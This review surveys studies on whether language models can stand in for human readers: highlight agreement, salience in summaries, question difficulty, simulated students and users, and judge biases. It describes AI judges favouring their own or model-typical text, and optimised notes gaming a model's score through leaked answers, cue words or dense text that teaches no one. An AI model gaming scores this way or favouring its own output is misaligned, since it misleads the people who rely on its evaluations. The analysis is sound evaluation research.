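| GPT-5.4, asked twice | 0.272 | 3.8 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude come from rival companies, yet they agreed with each other twice as much as GPT-4o agreed with itself. They also agreed more than about 93% of the 153 model pairs, so the median pair is a better guide. In 28 pairs, the models agreed less than two human readers did. Some small models often returned the sentences in their original order, so their agreement was low partly because they failed to do the task.

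Choosing dissimilar models would not have helped. Pairs of models that differed in company, country, size and open availability still had a median of 0.105. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors on exam questions become more alike as the models improve. Something similar happens here with choices that have no right answer.

### How much of the gap comes from the method

A model's 14 sentences are its top choices, but a reader's 14 are a random sample of everything that reader highlighted, typically about 21 sentences. Nakayashiki and Watanabe therefore repeated the comparison, sampling the models' choices in the same way. If a reader had highlighted 21 sentences, they took a model's top 21 and drew 14 of those at random. The excess agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude fell from 0.203 to 0.122, which halved the gap between the models' excess agreement and the readers'.

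They report this check only for that pair. If the median pair also lost 40%, it would fall from 0.093 to about 0.056, just above the top of the margin of error for two readers, which runs from 0.029 to 0.052. The evidence that a typical pair of models agrees more than two people do is therefore much weaker than the headline figures suggest.

The models also shared an instruction, while one reader may have wanted a quotation and another a reminder. As a partial test of this, the researchers asked a model to predict what a reader would highlight instead of ranking sentences by importance. Compared with the agreement between two runs of the original instruction, the model's new choices agreed with its original ones only 39% as much. When the researchers only reworded the original instruction, the figure was 91%. A common goal may therefore explain much of the agreement between models, though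 the new instruction may just have produced poorer choices. Students preparing for the same exam also have a common goal, so they might agree more than these readers did.

It is not clear what the models agree on. The sentences that only models chose were about 20 characters longer than those that only readers chose, and appeared nearer the start. Once the researchers held length and position fixed, none of 11 surface features, such as definitions, capitalised words or the first person, reliably separated the two groups, so the developer could not tell from a sentence's style whether models or people would choose it.

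### How well one reader predicts another

Agreement with readers ranged from 0.006 for the weakest model to 0.047 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.040 between two readers. It was also higher among newer models, which the paper's title obscures:

| Models released in | With each other | With readers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.056 | 0.013 |
| 2026 | 0.178 | 0.037 |

Both figures roughly tripled. The 2026 models were mostly large commercial ones and the 2024 models mostly open ones, so size or type could explain the rise, as could release date. Four models that came out after the main analysis, GPT-5.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, agreed with readers at 0.029 to 0.042, again about as much as two readers agree with each other. Their median agreement with three leading models was 0.224.

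A low score for a model is hard to interpret when people score just as low. A reader who highlighted a page for a stranger would get only about half a sentence in 14 right beyond what length and position predict. The combined choices of six readers predicted another reader's choices with a score of only about 0.056, or 0.8 of a sentence. The best model reached 84% of that score and the median model 37%. In a 1961 experiment cited by Nakayashiki and Watanabe, people also chose different sentences from one another, and the same people chose differently when they repeated the task later.

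*Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026), by the same two researchers, compared models with readers as a group. It measured how much more often a model picked the most-highlighted sentences than other sentences of similar length and position. GPT-5.4 scored 0.184 and a single reader scored 0.182. These scores can't be compared with those above. Some of the model's score may come from memory, because the website publishes popular highlights on pages that search engines can find, and the models may have trained on them. If so, both models tested should have done better with older highlights, but only one did.

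So a model can stand in for one reader about as well as another reader can. The developer's argument needs something more, namely that the preferences two models share are the ones readers share. The published figures allow a rough estimate. On the 71 documents with enough readers, excess agreement was 0.036 between readers, 0.199 between GPT-5.4 and Claude, and 0.032 between GPT-5.4 and readers. Dividing the last figure by the geometric mean of the other two removes most of the effect of individual readers' noise:

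0.032 / √(0.036 × 0.199) ≈ 0.38.

A result of 1 would mean that the models' shared preferences are the same as the readers', and 0 would mean that they are unrelated. The estimate treats excess agreement like a covariance and assumes that Claude matches readers about as well as GPT-5.4 does. Randomly sampling readers' highlights lowers the top and bottom of the fraction by about the same factor, so it shouldn't distort the result much. The estimate is 0.38, which means that a passage both models favour is somewhat more likely to matter to readers, but readers don't share most of what the two models' preferences have in common.

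### What summaries keep

For *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues had 13 models summarise texts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, assuming that a model drops the least important content first. They drew up 10 to 21 questions for each of four kinds of text, such as what treatment a clinical trial tested, and checked how fully each summary answered them. They then instructed 18 experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how important it was for a summary to answer each question. Some of the models also gave ratings.

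Models from different companies often kept much the same content, and models from the same family were not consistently more alike than models from different families. The paper describes the models' agreement with the experts as weak to moderate, but the experts did not always agree with one another either. The table shows average correlations between rankings of importance, with summaries of randomly selected content in the last column.

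| Texts | Two experts | GPT-4o's ratings and experts | Llama 3.1 70B's summaries and experts | Random summaries and experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Clinical trials | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Related work in language research | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Discussions in astrophysics | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.11 |

For all four kinds of text, GPT-4o's ratings agreed with an expert's more closely than another expert's did. The differences are uncertain because each kind had only three to five experts, but there is no sign that GPT-4o disagreed with the experts more than they disagreed with one another.

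For clinical trials and related work, the content that Llama kept in its summaries matched the experts' priorities no better than random content did. All three physicians gave the highest rating to a trial's statistically significant results, yet models mostly left statistical significance out of summaries shorter than 100 words. The physicians rated a trial's recommendations for the future at only 2 out of 5 on average, and one wrote that readers should draw such conclusions themselves. The models' summaries usually included these recommendations.

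For the study note, the summaries are the more relevant comparison because the developer's program records what model A does with the note, not which points it rates as important. In this experiment, the models' behavior was a poorer guide to experts' priorities than the best models' direct answers about which points were important.

### Which questions students get wrong

Exam boards normally find out how hard a question is by trying it on students, which is slow and expensive. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could replace this step. They gave 21 models questions from four exams, along with the right answers, and asked how difficult each question was. The actual difficulty ratings came from students' results. For the American medical licensing exam, more than 300 medical students had tried each question.

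The models also took the exams. This gave a second measure of difficulty, in which a question counts as hard if many models get it wrong. The first two columns of figures show rank correlations with the real difficulty. The last column shows how many questions in the hardest third for students were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models.

| Exam | Average model's estimate | Models' own errors | Hard for students, easy for models |
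|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.13 | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.30 | 0.31 | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.30 | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.41 | 0.39 | 32.2% |

Newer models were not reliably better at this. GPT-4.1's estimates had the highest average correlation, 0.44, while GPT-5's averaged 0.34. Li and colleagues conclude that models' errors match students' results even less well than the models' estimates do. That is true of the better estimators, but for the average model, errors and estimates match about equally well.

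The last column shows a problem for the study note. A note can't help a model with material it has already learned, so the program could delete a passage on such material without lowering the model's score, even if the passage covers the point that students most often get wrong. Testing the note on models B, C and D would not reveal the loss if they had learned the material too. On the medical exam, this risk applies to most of the questions that students find hardest.

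Li and colleagues also report that the models' estimates resemble one another more than they resemble students' results, especially among stronger models. Averaging the estimates of several models helped on SAT mathematics, where the correlation rose from 0.56 for the best model to 0.66 for the best 14, then fell as the researchers added weaker ones. On the medical exam, adding models made the estimates worse almost immediately.

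No teachers estimated the difficulty of the same questions, so the comparison lacks a human benchmark. The paper cites earlier evidence that experts' difficulty ratings also match students' results only weakly. As with highlights, a model may score low because the task is hard for people too.

Telling models to behave like weak students usually changed their share of correct answers by less than one percentage point, so they still solved questions that a weak student would miss.

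### Models that fail where students fail

Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, had more success with a similar idea. They used 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from a national assessment of American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. A model answered each question up to 300 times, each time playing a pupil with a name and one of four described skill levels. They estimated how easy each question was from the share of simulated pupils who got it right.

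Averaged over ten models, these shares correlated with real pupils' results at 0.73, 0.72 and 0.74 in the three grades. The best three models together reached 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82, but the researchers picked those three after seeing the results, so the lower figures are safer. Asking the models directly what percentage of pupils would succeed gave correlations close to zero. The questions are public and the models may have trained on them, but if they had memorised pupils' results, asking for the percentages directly should have worked better.

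Acquaye and colleagues found that models that were worse at mathematics were often better at simulating pupils. Gemma-2-27B, which answered 74% of the questions correctly as itself, had a correlation of 0.78 in grade 12, while Qwen2.5-32B, which answered 93% correctly, had 0.51. But Llama-3-8B answered 81% correctly and had only 0.44, so weakness alone isn't enough. The developer might do better with a reader model that fails the questions her students fail than with the most capable one, but she would need some students' results to identify it.

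The simulated pupils were also much better at predicting how many real pupils would fail than which wrong answers they would choose. Their most common wrong answer matched the real pupils' on only 31% to 47% of the questions, depending on the model. The paper puts chance at 20% to 25%, but this counts the correct answer among the options. With three wrong options, random guessing would match a third of the time, so the worst models may have done no better than guessing. A note on confidence intervals has to correct the misunderstanding that students have, and a model that gets the same question wrong for a different reason may benefit from a different correction.

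## Surface features that model readers reward

A search that keeps whatever raises a model's score can change a note's style as well as its content. If the score is a model's rating of the text, as it was for He-Yueya and colleagues' worksheets, the search will favour features that models rate highly, such as length or a confident tone. These features matter less for the study note, because its developer scores it by how many questions model A gets right. But her search can still favour features that help a model answer without teaching a student anything, such as a sentence that repeats an exam question and its answer.

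### What raises a model's rating

A *judge* is a language model that rates texts or picks the better of two. Length is well known to influence judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares twelve judges with people who chose between the same responses in several languages. On each of five criteria, between 7 and 12 of the judges preferred the longer response more than people did. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compares four judges and finds no such bias in one of them, Skywork.

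Judges may also put style above accuracy. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Headings, lists, references and a confident tone could have a similar effect, because they make an answer look thorough and the people whose preferences shaped post-training may have rewarded them.

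Studies of people's performance give little reason to think that such features help. Ai and colleagues' model judges marked down some explanations for lacking depth, but those explanations had taught people to win a game. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, reading a one-sided case, which is similar to an assured tone, led to no statistically significant improvement in how accurately people judged answers. Neither did reading a full trace instead of its summary.

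### Self-preference

The developer might ask models B, C and D whether the teacher's note or the rewritten one is better. Their answers would be suspect because a language model wrote the rewritten note, and models can show *self-preference*, a tendency to favor their own text, or text like it, over equally good text by others.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote which, and chose the better one. For any two models, the average confidence each had that its own summary was better added up to more than 100%, which a difference in quality alone can't explain. All three models favoured their own summaries most strongly when the other summary was written by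 a person.

The researchers also asked the models which summary they had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on 500 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries increased as their accuracy did. Panickssery and colleagues took this as evidence that models favour their own text because they recognise it, but acknowledged that a correlation doesn't prove this.

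Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler cause, that models favour text that is familiar to them. They used responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of cases when they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested.

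That figure probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 comparisons, so the other 278 may include many close calls and careless votes, where even an unbiased judge would often pick GPT-4's answer.

The researchers tested familiarity using *perplexity*, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. Most of the open models they checked favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For most of them, it made little difference whether the model had written the answer itself. The researchers could not calculate perplexity for GPT-4, the model with the largest bias.

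Familiarity may not fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at the quarter of answers that were most predictable to each judge. Self-preference was still clear on programming tasks, with a ratio of 1.48 (1 means none), but had almost disappeared on health questions, at 1.03.

If familiarity explains even part of the effect, that part is a quirk the models share. The same kinds of text will be predictable to models with similar training data, so a note written by one model may get good ratings from all of them.

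### A taste that models share

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) compared models' choices with people's. They had five models write alternatives to 109 product descriptions from an online shop, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plots from Wikipedia. The same five models then saw one human-written and one model-written text for each item and chose which product, paper or film to recommend. Thirteen research assistants made some of the same choices. The table shows how often each group chose the model-written text.

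| Texts | People, GPT-4's text | Models, GPT-4's text | People, GPT-3.5's text | Models, GPT-3.5's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Abstracts | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products, moderate for abstracts and absent for GPT-3.5's film plots. Length probably doesn't explain the gap for abstracts, because the models' abstracts were at first two to three times as long as the human ones and the researchers adjusted the instructions until the lengths roughly matched. The film plots are a weaker comparison, because the models wrote them from only a title and a year and may have included different events.

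Yu objects in a published letter that models may simply write more effectively. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answer in *Reply to Yu et al* that they count as bias only how much more models prefer model-written text than people do, so writing that appeals equally to both would not count. This is a fair answer for products, though it rests on about six people for each kind of text, and the team agrees that larger samples are needed. The experiment also measured which text people chose, and people can choose a description that is no easier to understand.

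Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the same data to find out whether the models had favoured their own writing in particular. He runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. He wrote the share of cases in which model *j* chose text by model *i* as

*y*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + γ[*i* = *j*] + error,

where μ is the overall average, *a*ᵢ is the general appeal of model *i*'s writing and *b*ⱼ is model *j*'s general liking for model-written text. The bracket is 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ is the extra preference for its own.

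For product descriptions, models chose their own text over the human text 78.8% of the time and other models' text over the human text 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of text, models' extra preference for their own writing (γ) was 1.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from −0.8 to 4.6. A preference of 5 points would almost certainly have shown up in the data. By contrast, every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time.

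These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and related models may still favour one another. *Who Judges Matters* (Żatuchin, 2026), in which no model judged its own output, found a preference of 3.4 to 8.4 points for text from the judge's own family. But if models mostly share the same preferences, the developer would get almost the same opinion three times by asking models from three rival companies to approve the study note.

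### Whether the preferred text is better

A model that writes better than its rivals should prefer its own text. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using problems with checkable answers. Eleven judge models compared their own solutions with those of seven other models. In pairs where exactly one solution was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 96.6% of the time when it chose its own solution to a mathematics problem.

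But when the model's own solution was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model was seldom wrong. It may have repeated the same error when judging that it made when solving the problem, rather than preferring its own work. Judges made fewer of these mistakes when they reasoned at length first.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added a control for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg also led the study of transfer utility.) They replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one by another model and measured how much less often the judge chose it. On a set of general requests, Qwen2.5-7B chose its own inferior answer 37.6% of the time, 4.9 percentage points more often than it chose other models' inferior answers. For Gemma-2-9B, the rate was 43.5% and the difference was 22.9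 points. When the researchers repeated four earlier studies with this control, about half of the results stayed statistically significant.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference among ten judges after accounting for answer quality and for two judges that gave nearly everything high marks. So models' preference for their own text is often small or justified by its quality, and it varies between judges.

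This reply doesn't rule out the preference that models share. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, also found that judges showed little favouritism towards models from their own company, but it notes that comparing judges reveals only biases that differ between them. If all the judges liked model-typical phrasing, the comparison would not show it. Laurito and colleagues could detect such a liking because they also asked people.

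### What scoring by task success removes

Scoring a text by what a model can do with it removes much of the effect of style. Chen, Jin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rate passages written by people and by models. Every passage contained the right answer to a question. Both models rated the model-written passages higher for quality. When asked instead how suitable a passage was for answering the question, GPT-3.5 no longer showed a significant preference, but Llama 2's preference grew on one of the two sets of questions.

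The researchers then gave each model a question with two passages, a true one written by a person and a false one written by the model itself. The models took their answer from the true passage in 67% to 81% of cases. Their own knowledge of the answer helped, but if they had simply preferred their own writing, they would have chosen the false passage more often. The models also showed no consistent preference for passages longer than 300 words.

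Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) measured task success itself in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program looks up documents and adds them to a model's prompt. Four small open models answered 2,391 factual questions using five Wikipedia pages per question, at least one of which contained the answer. The researchers changed only how the pages were written. The table gives results for two of the models. "Answer kept" is the share of pages containing the answer that still supported it after the change.

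| What the model received | Length | Answer kept | Qwen 3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pages | – | – | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Original pages | 100% | 98.6% | 81.3% | 80.0% |
| Paraphrase | 105% | 99.2% | 81.2% | 79.8% |
| Lists of facts | 121% | 98.6% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| Half the words deleted by a program | 47% | 98.5% | 79.0% | 77.6% |
| Summary written with the question in view | 1.7% | 95.2% | 80.8% | 80.7% |
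| Extract chosen by matching words | 3.6% | 52.8% | 60.7% | 58.9% |

Wording, list format and length made little difference as long as the text still contained the answer. A third model behaved similarly, while Mistral-Nemo did somewhat better with shorter texts. The models also did no better with text rewritten by a larger model from their own family. On this evidence, there is little reason for the developer's program to add headings or length for their own sake.

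The scoring also puts little pressure on the rewriting process to remove these surface features. A language model does the rewriting, so the note may drift towards a model's usual style even if the score doesn't reward that style. Format can also matter more in instructions than in reference pages. Ross and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a prompt's separators or capital letters altered accuracy by up to 76 points.

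### What it leaves in place

Ross and colleagues' summaries also show that a good task score doesn't mean a text will help every reader. At 1.7% of the original length, the summaries were little more than the answer with some context, yet the models did as well with them as with the full pages. They would serve someone looking up one fact just as well as the full pages, but not a student who has to answer different questions next week.

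*Answer leakage* means that a text gives away the answers to the questions used to score it. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, explanations like the bare phrase "discount shop retail shop" helped a model most. A study note can leak an answer less obviously, with a sentence such as "If the interval for a difference includes zero, choose option C." Models A, B, C and D all get the question right, but a student learns no reason that would apply to another question.

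Model readers may also favor text that repeats the wording of the question. Chen, Jin and colleagues had models write passages directly from a question and its answer. Given one of these passages and an ordinary one with the same answer, GPT-3.5 named the question-specific passage as its source in 86% and 75% of cases on the two sets of questions. Llama 2 did so in only 38% and 57%, so the effect may not hold for all models. The test used 100 passages from each set and measured which passage the model cited, not whether it answered better. A note that repeats the questions' wording would probably help a model find the right paragraph, but not a student who meets the same problem in other words.

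Cue words work by drawing on knowledge the model already has. The four models in Ross and colleagues' experiment answered 40% to 52% of the questions without any pages. A phrase such as "repeated sampling" might bring up knowledge that an exam question alone does not. Gibberish prompts are an extreme case, since they raise scores without stating anything. A higher task score therefore doesn't show whether a text explained something or only supplied a cue.

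Dense notation also transfers between models. Deleting half the words made the Wikipedia pages incoherent but lowered the scores of the two models in the table by only 2 to 3 points, whereas the students in Zhu and colleagues' study were less accurate with BabelTele. The score doesn't measure how long a person would need to decode the text.

A long run of near-duplicate solved problems may help a model match a new question to the most similar one. Even when Ross and colleagues supplied five exact copies of the page with the answer instead of one, accuracy hardly changed for Qwen and Llama, though Mistral-Nemo lost 4 points. Forty solved problems that differ only in their numbers would therefore do little harm to model A's accuracy, but most students would stop reading long before the end.

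### Removing features and testing again

The developer may not be able to spot these features by reading the note, just as Nakayashiki and Watanabe found no surface feature that separated the sentences models highlighted from those people did. She can instead remove one feature at a time and measure the gain again, preferably on questions that the program never used:

1. Match the length of the rewritten note to the teacher's, and check that the shorter version still covers the same points.
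2. Strip out headings, bold type and lists, leaving plain paragraphs.
3. Delete sentences that answer a test question outright. To find them, she can give model A one sentence at a time with the questions and see which answers it gets right only then.
4. Have a person who knows statistics but hasn't seen the questions paraphrase the whole note.

According to Żatuchin, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that rewriting two answers in the same style cut models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. It is better for a person to do the rewriting, because a model might put model-typical phrases back in.

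These tests can raise the developer's confidence above 71%, the most she could reach by adding more models of the same sort. After gains on three second readers, she was 70% confident that the gains came from usable content. Suppose a gain has a 0.8 chance of surviving a paraphrase if it comes from usable content and a 0.3 chance if it comes from a quirk (both numbers are invented). If the gain survives, her confidence rises to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.09), or about 86%.

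In the example below, also with invented numbers, most of the gain doesn't survive. Model A answers 100 new questions.

| Note | Correct | Gain over no note |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | – |
| Rewritten note | 62 | +14 |
| Rewritten note, paraphrased | 53 | +5 |
| Teacher's note | 56 | +8 |
| Teacher's note, paraphrased | 55 | +7 |

On the 50 questions that guided the search, the rewritten note raised A's score by 15 answers, or 30 percentage points. On new questions the gain was 14 points, which suggests that about half of the original gain was specific to the old ones. Paraphrasing the note removes another 9 points. Paraphrasing the teacher's note removes only 1, so paraphrasing in general doesn't seem to be the problem, and something in the rewritten note's particular wording was helping A.

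Whatever the paraphrase removed may still be useful to students. Suppose the note defined a 95% confidence interval by saying that 95% of intervals built this way contain the true value, and the paraphrase changed this to "there is a 95% chance that the true value lies in this interval". The paraphrase now makes the mistake that the note should correct, so A's score would have fallen because content was lost. A second statistician should therefore compare the two versions and correct any changed or missing claims in new words. If A's score then recovers, the drop came from lost content; otherwise, a cue or another quirk is the more likely cause.

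The remaining 5 points don't measure human benefit either. Leaked answers survive paraphrase, as they did in Ross and colleagues' experiment, and so does a structure that relies on exact recall. The lost 9 points also don't mean that students would gain less than A did, because the note may contain a good example that didn't help A only because A already knew the material.

The numbers are also uncertain. If, out of 100 questions, A got 15 right only with the original wording and 6 right only with the paraphrase, the standard error of the 9-point difference is √(15 + 6 − 9²/100), or about 4.5 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from roughly 0 to 18 points. With 400 questions and the same proportions, it would run from about 5 to 13 points.

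## Simulated users and real users

In the tests so far, model A answers the exam questions itself. The developer could instead have a model play a first-year student who reads the note, asks about anything unclear and then takes the exam. Researchers who build chat assistants often work this way, with one model as the assistant and another, the *simulated user*, playing a person who wants help. The simulated user is a reader model, and the assistant's writing is scored by how well it does. Several teams have also run this setup with people in place of the simulated user, so their results directly test whether what helps a model also helps people.

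### Medical advice

The best-known comparison is a University of Oxford study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, released as a preprint, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), and later published in *Nature Medicine*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems, ten in all, and asked what condition might be the cause and what the patient should do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned people to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source. They also tested the models alone and had a model play the patient.

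| Who answered | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% |
| Simulated patients with a model's help | 60.7% |
| People using their own sources | 47.0% |
| People with a model's help | at most 34.5% |

The models alone were right about what to do next 56.3% of the time, but people using a model were right at most 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

People did worse with the assistants than with their usual sources. A developer who had seen only the results from the simulated patients and the control group would have expected people to do better with the assistants.

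In the transcripts, people often described the problem incompletely. One person given a gallstone scenario mentioned severe stomach pains after a takeaway but not where the pain was, and the model suggested indigestion. People also failed to use what the model told them. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, about twice as often as people named one in their final answers.

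Only the second loss applies to the study note. Students reading it don't have to describe anything, but they do have to pick out the right sentence from several plausible ones, and the simulated patients seem to have been much better at that than real ones.

### Customers and their simulators

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examined simulated customers on τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks. The simulated customer gets instructions, such as to return one order and change another. An AI agent has to look up the records, follow the shop's rules and make the changes. The agent succeeds if it leaves the shop's database exactly as it should be and tells the customer everything the instructions ask for.

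The researchers first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. On 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The choice of customer model changed the agent's score by almost 9 points, although the newer models may have seen the tasks in training.

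People from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer in 18 of these tasks. To choose the 18 tasks, the researchers had run every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They took three tasks that never succeeded, three that succeeded once, and so on up to three that succeeded all five times.

With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. This rate is not comparable to the 67.8% above, because a larger share of the 18 tasks are hard. The researchers chose the tasks in a way that guarantees an average of 50% with simulated customers, so the overall difference is only about 5 points.

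The differences are larger at individual levels of difficulty. Seshadri and colleagues summarise them with a *calibration error*:

calibration error = Σ *w*ᵢ |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|.

Here *h*ᵢ is the agent's success rate with people on tasks of difficulty level *i*, *s*ᵢ is its success rate with simulated customers, and *w*ᵢ is the share of people's attempts at that level. The result is 0 if the agent's success rate is the same with simulated and real customers at every level. For the American participants, it was 15.1 points.

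Two levels contributed most to the error. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans, so the simulation was 30.8 points too low. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with a simulated customer, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans, so the simulation was 21.0 points too high. The two errors average 25.9 points in size, but only about 5 if they are allowed to offset each other. An accurate overall score can therefore hide large errors on particular tasks.

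Chance may explain part of the first error. An agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time in the long run still has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so some of the "0%" tasks probably had long-run success rates above zero, even with simulated customers. Chance is a less likely explanation for the second error, because with more runs, success rates on the 60% tasks would tend to move towards the average for all retail tasks, which was higher.

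The error also depended on who the people were. It was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent's success rates with these two groups were 50.6% and 39.4%. Differences in success between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A developer who checks a simulator against one group of students can't assume that it fits another.

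### A larger comparison

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on all 165 τ-bench tasks, which cover airlines as well as shops. The agent, the newer GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. With most general-purpose simulators it succeeded more often, up to 77.8% of the time. Its success rate was lower with four models that developers had trained specially to imitate people, which the researchers attributed to trouble following the instructions rather than to greater realism.

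These people were in three groups that each did every task, so the difference between groups can serve as a benchmark for the simulators' calibration error. A similar formula puts that difference at 8.1 points. GPT-4o, the best-calibrated simulator in the main results, differed from people by 9.6 points, and GPT-5.1 by 17.2. Some of the 15.1 points in *Lost in Simulation* may therefore be ordinary variation between groups of people.

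GPT-4o was also among the simulators that wrote least like people. It scored 31.5 out of 100 on communication style, while one group of people compared with another scored 87.4. A simulator can write unlike people and still give about the right success rates. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some features of its writing became more human, but its calibration error on 50 tasks rose from 18 to 29 points.

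Zhou and colleagues combined style, behaviour, calibration and ratings into one index, on which the best simulator scored 76.0 and people scored 92.7. Models that rank higher on a general leaderboard did not reliably score higher on the index. The researchers argue that a result is less likely to depend on one model or prompt if several simulators agree on it, but that this agreement can't replace a check with people. They recommend that people repeat a smaller set of the tasks, and developers can also use those people's results to correct the simulated scores.

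### Reliance and first clicks

A text can help people only if they decide to use it. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) tried to use language models to reproduce the results of Rel-A.I., an earlier experiment in which 50 people saw only the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on confident openings 83% to 90% of the time, depending on the subject, and on hesitant ones 6% to 15% of the time. The closest model missed these rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. It missed the differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, by 8.3 points. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the experiment with new people would miss those differences by about 3.5 points, and that assuming no difference between subjects would miss them by 4.6. One larger model ranked the 15 combinations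 of subject and wording almost as people did (a correlation of 0.87), mainly because it trusted confident wording more, but its rates were off by 30.9 points. All the models were open ones from around 2024, so these figures may not hold for current models. The human benchmark is approximate because the original experiment published only averages.

An even simpler task is looking at a picture of a web page and choosing where to click first. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *What Would GPT Click*, took 12 such studies from companies and other organisations, with 3,431 participants and 45 tasks, and had GPT-4.1 predict the clicks. The model's most popular choice matched people's in 71% of tasks, but the distribution of clicks differed significantly in 53%. People clicked on an average of 9.0 different places per task and the model on 5.4, so it tended to miss the less common choices, including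 mistakes that a designer would want to know about. GPT-5.2 was no more accurate, with or without reasoning, and adding detailed descriptions of the participants didn't improve accuracy either. When the model played one participant at a time instead of predicting for the whole group, nearly all its "participants" clicked on the same place. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, which runs a platform for user research with real people, so they have a commercial interest in this result.

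### Why simulated users differ

One likely cause is that the simulated user already knows what the assistant knows. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took real conversations in which ChatGPT had challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and compared the user's actual next message with what a simulator, GPT-6 Luna, wrote at the same point. The table shows how often real and simulated users disputed what the assistant had said, split by whether another model judged the assistant's position correct.

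| The assistant | Its position | Real users | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user | Correct | 19% | 21% |
| Challenged the user | Incorrect | 24% | 49% |
| Endorsed the user's view | Correct | 7% | 16% |
| Endorsed the user's view | Incorrect | 12% | 58% |

Real users mostly objected when the assistant disagreed with them, whereas Luna, which simulated users, objected when the assistant was wrong. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant partly agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained why it fails.

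If a study note defined a confidence interval wrongly, a simulated student might spot the error and answer the exam question correctly, while a real student might learn the wrong definition. Testing the note on simulated students would then not reveal its most important fault.

Huang's evidence is limited because models did all the labelling, and two models agreed only moderately on which positions were correct. Other simulators also behaved differently. Two Claude models reacted to being challenged about as strongly as people did, although they disputed far too much overall.

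Telling a model to ignore some of what it knows works only partly. When Huang told Luna to use only the knowledge the user had shown, the effect of correctness on its objections fell from 41 to 31 percentage points. Luna corrected its own side less often but still disputed challenges it judged wrong. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" Is Not Enough*, limited what a simulated pupil should know to a given text and stage of development. They also found that describing the pupil in the prompt was not enough to keep out the model's other knowledge.

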